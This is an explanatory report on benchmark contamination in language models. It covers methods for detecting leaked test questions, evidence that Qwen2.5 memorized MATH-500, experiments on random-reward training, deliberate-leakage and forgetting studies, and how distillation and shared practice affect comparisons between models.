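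Likelihood tests, like the one in the GSM1k study, require access to the model but not to its training data. They flag a question if the model gives its tokens clearly higher probabilities than those of similar text it can't have seen. A variant called min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, because most unseen passages contain a few improbable words. Predictable text causes false alarms, since a phrase like "how much money does she have left" is probable after almost any shopping problem. That may be one reason likelihood was only loosely related to how much models had overfit to GSM8K.

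In a completion test, the model gets the first part of a question and writes the rest. It scores a hit if its text matches the true ending exactly or, under a looser rule, overlaps with much of it. Some endings follow naturally from the opening, so a model can score a hit on a question that wasn't in its training data. A model that has memorized a question can also fail the exact-match rule by changing one word.

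The last method lets the model keep writing after it has answered a test question. If it then writes a different question from the same test, with the right answer, the prompt can't have supplied the text. False alarms are rare but can happen when test items are nearly identical, as in WinoGrande, a language test made up of pairs of sentences that differ by one word. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that four models each reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, including two that reproduced little of most other tests. Finding no reproduced questions is only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the test, because it may have memorized a question but never write it without a cue.

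Indirect methods are poor at detecting the faint traces that ordinary web training leaves. In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) collected 100 problems, half from OpenWebMath, a web collection in the tested models' training data, and half from offline documents and 2025 contests. Mathis tried a test of how well a model predicts short runs of tokens, a test for near-identical answers across repeated attempts, and min-K%. None of these methods, alone or combined, reliably separated the seen problems from the new ones. Many earlier studies had deliberately contaminated models through extra training, which probably leaves a stronger trace. With 100 problems, the experiment could have missed a weak ability to detect contamination, but a method that weak couldn't establish that a model is uncontaminated.

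### Qwen2.5 and the missing halves of MATH-500 questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much stronger traces in Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. They gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each question and had them continue the text, always choosing the most probable next token.

One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* can be any divisor of 24 except 1. Researchers gave two models the start of the question, cut off before it mentions 2<sup>24</sup>. Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest word for word and answered 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question about divisors and answered that.

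The table shows how often each model reproduced the last 40% of a question exactly.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a US school contest) | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

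Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, and its high completion rates don't extend to those tests. They also show how often a model can complete a question by guessing. Given 80% of each question, all three models completed 4% to 5% of LiveMathBench and 10% to 17% of AIME 2025 exactly. Completing a question from 80% of its text is therefore weak evidence that a model saw it in training, but completing more than half of MATH-500 from 60% of each question is overwhelming evidence. Llama's 3.8% on MATH-500 is 19 questions. It may have seen a few of them, or they may be short questions with predictable endings.

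Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing 60% of their text, and 41.2% after seeing only 40%. Llama correctly answered 2.4% after seeing 60%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama scored 1.0%.

The model need not have memorized these answers. Once it has rebuilt a question, it can solve it, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is good at competition problems. Wu and colleagues take the coherent reasoning and occasional program code in its responses as a sign that worked solutions leaked too. That is plausible, since many MATH problems were on websites with solutions, but a capable model would also write coherent reasoning even if it remembered only the question. The experiment establishes that the questions leaked, but not how many answers the model recalled or how many it would have got anyway.

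The contaminated model is small. Its instruction-tuned version solved more than 80% of MATH but fewer than 60% of the chained grade-school pairs. If that version retains the leaked questions, memorization may have raised its MATH score and made the capability gap between it and frontier models look smaller than it is.

To get problems that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. The resulting test, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems of each length. One five-step problem is

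45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81².

The inner bracket is 5 − 42,875 = −42,870, so the fraction adds about 0.000365 to 2,025 + 6,561, giving 8,586.000365. With the usual chat formatting, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy declined gradually as the number of steps grew, as expected of models that calculate imperfectly, and the results show no sign of recall.

### Rewards from a coin toss

The leaked questions mattered for a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. In the usual method for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to each training problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the rewarded solutions more probable. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program with random rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct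 rewards.

Shao and colleagues suggest that training amplifies habits the model already had. One is writing its reasoning as program code without running it, which rose from 65% of responses to more than 90%. They also report that random rewards often fail to help Llama and OLMo models, and warn that gains from such rewards don't reflect a real improvement in ability.

Wu and colleagues proposed that training with random rewards helped Qwen retrieve leaked material. If Qwen benefits from these rewards because it is good at mathematics, it should also benefit on fresh problems, but if it benefits because MATH-500 leaked, the gain should disappear on fresh problems.

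They trained the model on 700 RandomCalculation problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step and once with ten-step expressions. A model almost never gets every decimal place right, so they gave partial credit for near misses. With *a* for the model's answer and *b* for the correct one, the reward was

*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Answering 8,586.5 to the problem above would earn about 0.75. With these rewards the model improved steadily, and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favored wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

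They also found a simpler explanation for part of the MATH-500 gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, meaning it has not yet been trained to act as a chat assistant. Putting questions in a chat format lowered its score substantially, and much of the apparent improvement only reversed that drop.

These findings undermine the claim that random rewards taught Qwen2.5 to reason better, because format and recall could account for most of the gain on MATH-500. They don't prove that leaked questions caused the gain. RandomCalculation is new, but it also differs from MATH-500 in its subject, answers and reward formula, and any of these differences could have stopped random rewards from working.

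In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) used LiveMathBench, which is more similar to MATH-500, as a control. Scores there rose only slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the gains came from better formatting. After training with incorrect rewards, Qwen assigned higher probability to answers on MATH-500 but lower probability to the full text of the problems. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on the leaked tests by adjusting particular units in its middle layers. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and better formatting alone can cause that change.

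*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) challenges the contamination account by reporting similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Its explanation is that a stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards harm it less. The paper relies mainly on MATH-500, but Llama3.1-8B could complete few of that benchmark's questions, so leaks are a poor explanation for the Llama gains.

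*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on freshly generated arithmetic word problems instead of MATH-500. At the end of general pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. Shortly after the developers switched to a curated, more task-focused data mix, the same procedure raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a starting level of 13.5%. The effect was erratic, however. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average produced nearly all of the gain, and the average change across the twelve versions from this later stage ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

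In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Leaked questions cannot explain the improvement, because the training questions were random tokens.

Random rewards can therefore help a model even without contamination. But they contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model already had, whether a format, a skill it used unreliably or a memorized question. Qwen2.5 had memorized many of the questions in MATH-500.

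### An audit of four base models

In November 2026, Qin and colleagues looked for leaked test questions in four open base models from Chinese companies. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then disabled the signals that normally end a response. The model answered and kept writing until it reached a length limit. A program compared everything the model wrote with the other questions in the same test, excluding any in the prompt.

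They count an item in their main results only if the full question and the reference answer both match, ignoring capitalization and spacing. For GSM8K, the answer is the final number, so the worked solution doesn't have to match.

The first GSM8K test question is about a woman named Janet who sells duck eggs. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it, then wrote the next two questions in the test file with worked solutions, including one about a robe and its bolts of fiber. The matching order suggests that the model trained on the test file itself rather than on scattered copies of its questions.

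| Model | GSM8K questions reproduced | With answers | MATH-500 questions reproduced | With answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 4.7% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 5.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 82.0% | 80.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros for MATH-500 don't rule out that the models trained on it. ERNIE reproduced ten of its questions without an exactly matching answer, and the researchers say that finding no match doesn't prove the data is clean. The method is also poorly suited to MATH-500, because a model that had memorized the full MATH test file would tend to continue in that file's order, and only one in ten of the file's 5,000 problems is in MATH-500. The length limit was also about half that for GSM8K, which left less room for further questions.

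The audit shows that contamination varies enormously between current models. The paper's title refers to a trend, but it is less clear whether contamination is getting worse in base models, because the audit measured each one once and included no earlier models for comparison.

### The Anti-Hack score

Qin and colleagues also calculated an Anti-Hack score for each model, which counts every reproduced question as wrong but keeps it in the total. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.21% to 17.21%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's falls from 84.15% to 83.62%.

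ERNIE's 17.21% is not an estimate of how well it would do on new problems. The calculation assumes that without the leak it would have failed every question it reproduced, including the easiest ones. Since it reproduced 80.1% of the test, it couldn't have scored above 19.9% however good it was at mathematics. The percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of questions:

| ERNIE on GSM8K | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
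|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced with answers | 1,057 | 976 | 92% |
| Not reproduced | 262 | 227 | 87% |
| Whole test | 1,319 | 1,203 | 91% |

If the 262 remaining questions were unseen and as hard as the others, ERNIE's clean accuracy would be about 87% and its inflation between 4 and 5 points. Both assumptions may be wrong. A model that trained on the test file probably saw all of it, so it may have recalled some of those 262 answers. The remaining questions may also be harder than the others, because longer questions are harder to reproduce perfectly and may be harder to solve. The true clean accuracy could be well below 87%, and the Anti-Hack score is a lower bound only if the questions that still earn credit are uncontaminated.

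The same problem affects rankings. Averaged over 20 tests, ERNIE ranks first of the four models on the original score (85.17) but last on the Anti-Hack score (68.55). Its original lead can't be trusted, but it may not be the weakest model, because a model loses Anti-Hack points for every question it can recite, including those it could have solved.

### What outsiders can check in closed models

Almost all of this evidence concerns open models, because outsiders can't run most of these tests on closed ones. A search needs the training data. A likelihood test needs the probability of every token in the question, which companies such as OpenAI no longer provide. The continuation test needs a base model that will keep writing after it has answered, but frontier developers normally give customers only the finished assistant.

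Anyone can still give a closed model half a question and ask for the rest. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o with half-finished solutions. But developers train assistants to be helpful and often to avoid reciting text, so a failure to complete the question is weak evidence about the training data. Published work therefore includes detailed findings about Qwen and ERNIE but hardly anything comparable about GPT-4 or Claude. This difference reflects how much access researchers have to each model, and it would exist even if the closed models were just as contaminated.

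For closed models, outsiders depend on what the developers disclose. OpenAI discloses the most about the 2024 models, but it didn't report the same check for MATH's test set as it did for GSM8K's. It also acknowledged that its string search produces misses and false alarms.

Anthropic's paper on the Claude 3 models mentions removing duplicates and filtering the training data, but gives no count of GSM8K or MATH test questions found there. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* describes heavy filtering of web pages for quality and gives no such count either. Filtering for quality wouldn't remove test questions, which tend to be clear and well written. Phi-3-mini also trained on text written by other language models, and a model trained on GSM8K can respond to a request for practice questions with reworded GSM8K problems, which an exact-string search would miss. Outsiders can run likelihood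 and completion tests on Phi-3-mini because its weights are public, but they can't search its training data.

Scores and release dates offer another way to look for leaks in closed models. In February 2026, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared frontier models' results on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the GSM1k study.) All the models were newer than MATH-500, but only those released after February 6, 2025 could have trained on that year's AIME. If AIME questions leaked, the later models should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. The researchers fitted the equation

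logit(*y*) = *α* + *β* logit(*m*) + *γP*,

where *y* is a model's accuracy on AIME 2025, *m* is its accuracy on MATH-500, and *P* is 1 for models released after the contest and 0 for the rest. The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A positive *γ* means that later models do unexpectedly well on AIME.

Across 90 models, *γ* was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang, Jin and colleagues find no clear evidence that AIME 2025 scores are inflated, but conclude that modest inflation remains possible.

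Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. Later models were more often trained to reason at length, which may help more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500, so *γ* could be positive without any leak. A release date is also a poor guide to when training ended, and a model released in late February 2025 had probably finished most of its training before the contest. Leaks of MATH-500 that raised later models' scores more than earlier ones' could hide a leak of AIME, because the equation would predict AIME scores that were too high for the later models. The test would not detect MATH-500 leaks that raised all the models' scores equally.

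## Training experiments with leaked and clean data

To measure how a leaked test affects scores, researchers train several copies of one model, change only how often the test appears in the training data, and compare the results. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the leak is the cause. Comparing finished models can't establish this, because any two also differ in size, training data and training methods. Repeating GPT-4's training several times would cost far too much, so these experiments use small models and look for trends as model size increases.

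### Leaking a test on purpose

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They mixed in up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including the worked solutions, and trained a separate model for each combination of model size and copy count. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. Extra copies of the test set replaced web pages, so models of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

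With up to 10 copies, accuracy on the leaked problems stayed near that of the clean models, which solved almost none. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum. The researchers then changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems, but not both. No model they tested on these versions, at any size and with up to 316 copies, scored above 0.04% (2 problems in 5,000). The models had memorized the text without learning any usable mathematics from it.

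These models had no underlying mathematical ability, so their scores collapsed completely when the problems were reworded. A frontier model that had memorized the same problems could still work out many of the reworded ones, so its score would fall much less. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a more capable model could learn something general from leaked solutions.

The leak affected the models long before it raised their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. They fitted the equation

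*L* = *E* + *KC*<sup>−*α*</sup>,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. *E* fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 97% per token. A single copy was enough to bring almost all the models below the clean limit of 3.594. The researchers conclude that one leaked copy can be worth more than an infinite amount of clean training.

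That conclusion depends on extrapolating from five very small models. If a loss of 3.594 were a true limit, no model trained on this clean text could give the next token of a solution a typical probability above 3%, which is hard to believe of text full of routine algebra. The finding that one copy clearly lowers the loss without raising accuracy is more reliable. It fits the GSM1k study, in which the Llemma models gave GSM8K's questions high likelihoods but had almost no overfit drop.

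The researchers also found a bug in a widely used grading program. The program removed the box around each answer before passing the answer to a tool that needed the box to find it. As a result, it accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions. Some MATH scores from before the developers fixed the bug in August 2025 may be too low.

### Long solutions and random sampling

Randomness in how a model picks its next token could disrupt memorized solutions. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1, it picks each token with the probability it assigned to that token. Scores barely changed up to a temperature of 0.56. At 1, models trained on 10 copies or fewer lost about half of their already tiny scores, while the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of up to 40, to the level of models trained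 on clean data.

Random sampling lowers accuracy so much because one wrong token can take the model off the memorized text, and a longer solution has more tokens where this can happen. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a second equation. They found that the loss at token number *t* is usually close to *E* + *At*<sup>−*α*</sup>, with *E*, *A* and *α* fitted separately for each model. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reproducing a whole solution of *T* tokens:

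*P*(*T*) ≈ exp(−*E*(*T* − 1) − *A*(*T*<sup>1−*α*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *α*)).

The next table uses invented values to illustrate the three patterns this equation allows.

| Pattern | Values | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant risk of error at each token | *E* = 0.01, *A* = 0 | 37% | 2% |
| A risk that shrinks slowly | *E* = 0, *A* = 0.05, *α* = 0.5 | 41% | 15% |
| A risk that shrinks quickly | *E* = 0, *A* = 0.5, *α* = 2 | 61% | 61% |

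In the last row, a model that gets through the first few tokens is almost certain to finish. The researchers associate this pattern with heavy contamination, but they are inconsistent about how accuracy falls with length. The main text describes exponential decline at low contamination, while a figure caption describes it at high contamination and higher temperatures.

They call high temperature a "truth serum" because it removes the benefit of memorization. It could be a useful check on closed models, since it doesn't require the training data. But random sampling also causes errors in models that calculate, and a model that has memorized only a final answer needs to reproduce only a few tokens. A score that doesn't drop at high temperature is therefore evidence against word-for-word recall of long solutions, but not against recall of short answers.

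### Larger models and the same leak

Larger models gained more from the same number of copies of the MATH test, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training text. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies were about 21% of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found the same trend in models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, which also followed the Chinchilla rule. They used seven tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge, in which a model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Within each training run, they leaked different groups of questions different numbers of times and held back 10,000 questions for comparison.

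| Parameters | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the smallest model's score by 5.9 points and the largest model's by 15.6. At 144 copies, the smallest model gained more than the largest, because all the models scored near 100% and the larger ones had started higher.

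The earlier formula for inflation, *r*(1 − *C*), gives the share of leaked answers each model recalled. With four copies, that share is about 10% for the smallest model and 32% for the largest, which is 13 times as large. Nearly all of the increase occurred by 774 million parameters.

This weakens one reason for expecting leaks to favor small models. In the invented example at the start of this report, the frontier model had to recall about eleven times as many answers as the small model for leaks to exaggerate its lead. That ratio is larger than any in this table, but GPT-4 may also be much more than 13 times the size of Llama-2-7b. Size alone could therefore inflate a frontier model's score more than a small model's. GSM1k measured inflation directly on grade-school problems and found almost none in GPT-4's score.

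Four copies were enough to raise these scores, whereas raising MATH scores took far more. A small shift in probability can change which of a few answers a model chooses, but writing a solution from memory requires reproducing dozens or hundreds of tokens. The two experiments also used different models and training settings, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference. A few leaked copies probably inflate scores less on GSM8K and MATH, which require written solutions, than on multiple-choice tests.

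### Forgetting leaked questions

Models can also lose what they memorized. Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and leaked the questions between the first and second multiples of the recommended amount. One multiple later, every group of leaked questions still had inflated scores. After five multiples of clean text, even questions leaked 144 times gave no measurable advantage.

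*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this test with the same questions and also found substantial forgetting. The questions leaked 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage after five multiples, but the researchers suspect that the groups of questions were not quite comparable at the start.

Forgetting also occurred in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions from four tests, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B. The model's accuracy on the tests rose by an average of 17 points. They then trained it on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining schedule, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

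Two conditions made the models remember for longer. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, forgetting stopped before the advantage reached zero. Questions spread evenly through training left a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the beginning or end. A test that many websites have copied could appear throughout a training run.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If *γ*<sub>i</sub> is the learning rate at step *i* and *λ* is the strength of the decay, the fraction of an early update that survives to the end is

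*w* = Π(1 − *γ*<sub>i</sub>*λ*),

multiplied over all later steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and *λ* = 0.1, about 5% survives after 100,000 steps. In the 124-million-parameter model, actual forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. Applying the formula to larger training runs, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They had to assume Llama's value of *λ*, and the calculation says nothing reassuring about leaks late in training.

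Schaeffer and colleagues report that larger models lose the benefit of a leak more readily. They kept the number of leaked copies fixed and trained models for up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount. With few copies, the additional web text lowered the loss on MATH's test solutions. With many copies, it raised the loss because the model forgot more than it learned. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at 1 copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

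The researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the larger model got more new text at each stage, and it also had more memorized text to lose. Its greater forgetting therefore doesn't mean that larger models forget faster per token. When Bordt and colleagues compared two OLMo models, the one with 5.9 times as many parameters needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same share. The amount of new text per parameter seems to matter most.

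By that measure, some small models have more opportunity to forget than large ones. Phi-3-mini trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, about 43 times the Chinchilla amount for its size. Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion, about 11 times its Chinchilla amount. An early leak of the same size would therefore tend to inflate the larger model's final scores more, but the timing of a leak could easily outweigh this.

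Later training stages can remove memorized text too. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's official training problems. This lowered the loss on the test solutions for models trained on fewer than 10 leaked copies and raised it for models trained on more. On problems with changed numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases. So the heavily contaminated models got slightly better at predicting new solutions while forgetting the leaked ones.

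### From small models to frontier models

The 100-copy figure may not apply to frontier models, which can be more than a thousand times as large. If the effect depends on the test's share of the training text, reaching 2% of a 15-trillion-token training run would take more than 200,000 copies of the MATH test. One hundred copies would be about 0.001% of the text and might have no effect. But if larger models need fewer exposures to memorize a passage, far fewer than 100 copies could be enough. The experiments cover too narrow a range of model sizes to show which effect would dominate.

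A frontier model can also combine partial memory with real ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct a leaked question and then solve it, but the models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment could not. A capable model might remember only the key trick and work out the rest, so a small leak could help it on a hard problem, though it has less to gain overall. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe this interaction between contamination and reasoning.

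### Learning from problems nobody has published

Training experiments can also test whether a model learns mathematics without any leaked questions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small, older model design, from scratch using only computer-generated word problems. The standard version has roughly 100 million parameters. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so the numbers stay small. For example, 17 + 13 = 30 becomes 7.

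In one of the easier problems, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. Each film studio has 12 more school daypacks than its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios combined. How many backpacks does Central High have?

1. Film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 30, which becomes 7.
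2. School daypacks in each film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 32, which becomes 9.
3. Backpacks in each film studio: 9 + 13 = 22.
4. Backpacks at Central High: 7 × 22 = 154, which becomes 16.

The full problem has its sentences in random order and includes facts about another school that the solution doesn't need. The researchers estimate that the harder set has at least 90 trillion solution templates, far too many for the model to store. They divided the templates between training and testing, so every test problem required a template that wasn't in the training data. A program checked every step of the model's solutions as well as the answer.

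| Training problems | Longest length in training | Longer problems | Much longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 operations | 99.3% (15 operations) | 92.0% (20 operations) | 77.9% (23 operations) |
| Up to 21 operations | 99.5% (21 operations) | 96.0% (28 operations) | 84.3% (32 operations) |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model learned a reasoning skill rather than a set of templates. The evidence for this is strong, because neither leaked questions nor stored solutions can explain success on new templates longer than any in training. But the skill weakened as problems got longer. If each operation had stayed as reliable as in the 15-operation problems, the model would have solved about 99% of the 23-operation problems instead of 77.9%.

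The model also seemed to plan. It rarely calculated a quantity the answer didn't require, even though it wrote no plan first. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal state just after the question, and it usually identified which quantities the solution would need. When the model did include an unnecessary step, the classifier had often wrongly marked that quantity as needed.

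Depth mattered more than parameter count. A model with 20 narrow layers solved 87.4% of 32-operation problems, while a model with 4 wide layers and about twice as many parameters solved 27.3%. The researchers suggest that tracing a long chain of dependencies takes many layers. They note that writing out the plan could reduce this need.

GPT-4 could not solve the 11-operation problems from a few examples, even with simpler arithmetic. So a tiny model can beat a frontier model on the one kind of problem it was trained on. Phi-3-mini could do the same on GSM8K without any leak, although the 11-operation problems use stilted language and require almost no everyday knowledge. Ye and colleagues are careful not to claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4.

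### How Phi-3-mini was trained

Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini in two phases. The first used mostly web pages, filtered for educational value, to teach language and general knowledge. The second combined a more strictly filtered part of those pages with text generated by other language models, to teach logical reasoning and "various niche skills". The filters also removed facts that would take up a small model's limited capacity, such as the result of a Premier League match. Microsoft then trained the model on selected examples, including mathematics, and finally on pairs of better and worse responses.

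The recipe grew out of earlier Phi models. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that the developers of phi-1.5 chose 20,000 topics and used them to generate about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 61.1% on GSM8K. Phi-3-mini scored 82.5%, and Phi-3.5-mini, which is the same size as Phi-3-mini, scored 86.2%.

Phi-3-mini's other scores match this account of its training. It beats Mixtral by 17.8 points on GSM8K but trails it by 18.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. If Microsoft had carelessly let public tests of every kind into the training data, we might expect a better TriviaQA score too. These scores don't rule out a leak limited to mathematics or deliberate training on GSM8K-style problems.

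The recipe could also make a leak more harmful. Synthetic text comes late in training, so the model has less time to forget it. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) reports that repeating synthetic data helped more than adding new web pages, and describes an experimental 13-billion-parameter model that trained on each source more than 20 times. If a reworded test question got into such data, the model would see it many times late in training.

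Microsoft compares Phi-3-mini with other companies' models but not with an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary web text, so the scores don't show how much its training data contributed. Other model families raise the same problem. Srivastava and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8% on GSM8K and Mistral-7B only 54.8%, and they attribute the difference mainly to Qwen's 18 trillion tokens of training data and its later training stages. That explanation is plausible, but leaked test questions could also contribute.

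### Learning from a stronger model's solutions

Since 2025, many developers have trained small models on stronger models' long solutions, a form of distillation. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) applied this approach to Phi-4-Mini, which, like Phi-3-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters. The first row of the table shows the model before this training. The second row comes from *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), which describes an earlier attempt. The other scores come from the developers' model card, *Phi 4 mini reasoning*.

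| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 3.8 billion | 10.0% | 71.8% |
| Earlier reasoning version | 3.8 billion | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 3.8 billion | 57.5% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 53.3% | 91.4% |
| o1-mini | not published | 63.6% | 90.0% |

The training cut o1-mini's lead over the small model on AIME from 53.6 points to 6.1 and put the small model ahead on MATH-500, without increasing the small model's size. A small model's low score can therefore reflect its training more than a fixed limit set by its size.

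Both tests were public before this training, so contamination may have inflated some of the improvement. Training on a stronger model's solution to a leaked test question is also contamination, and it gives the small model a complete worked answer to memorize. In MathArena's comparison of contests, inflation was usually at most 20 points. Subtracting 20 points from the AIME gain would still leave 27.5.

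Tests on newer problems make it unlikely that distillation only transfers leaked answers. DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model far outscored GPT-4o on AIME 2025, which was newer than both models. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model trained on o3-mini's solutions. It reports that every model tested did worse on recent AIME contests than on older ones. The older contests may have leaked more widely, or the newer ones may be harder.

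The skill a small model gains can also be narrow. In 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to solve problems, but it became no better at finding mistakes in proofs.

### Giving every model the same practice

One way to correct for some models having had more training on a test's style than others is to give them all the same training on it before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 open models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test to shape training, which includes training aimed at a benchmark and choosing the mix of training data that gives the best test scores.

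They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices more often. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at the same computing power.

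On GSM8K, the newer models' advantage over the older ones was 19.1 points. After the researchers trained every model three times through the same set of about 600,000 mathematics examples, the advantage fell to 0.5 points. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, as we would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar examples.

To check this explanation, the researchers used only the older models and gave practice to some copies. Those copies gained an advantage of 22.3 points on GSM8K, similar to that of the newer models, so unequal practice is enough to create a gap of the observed size. When both groups then got the full practice, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

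The extra training also changed how model families compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5 did better on GSM8K than Llama 2, while the older Pythia models scored close to zero. Afterwards, models from all three families scored about the same if they had used similar amounts of computing power. More computing power still brought higher scores, so equal practice didn't eliminate the advantage of larger training runs. That advantage can come from more training text rather than a larger model. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B because it had trained on enough additional text to use a similar amount of computing power.

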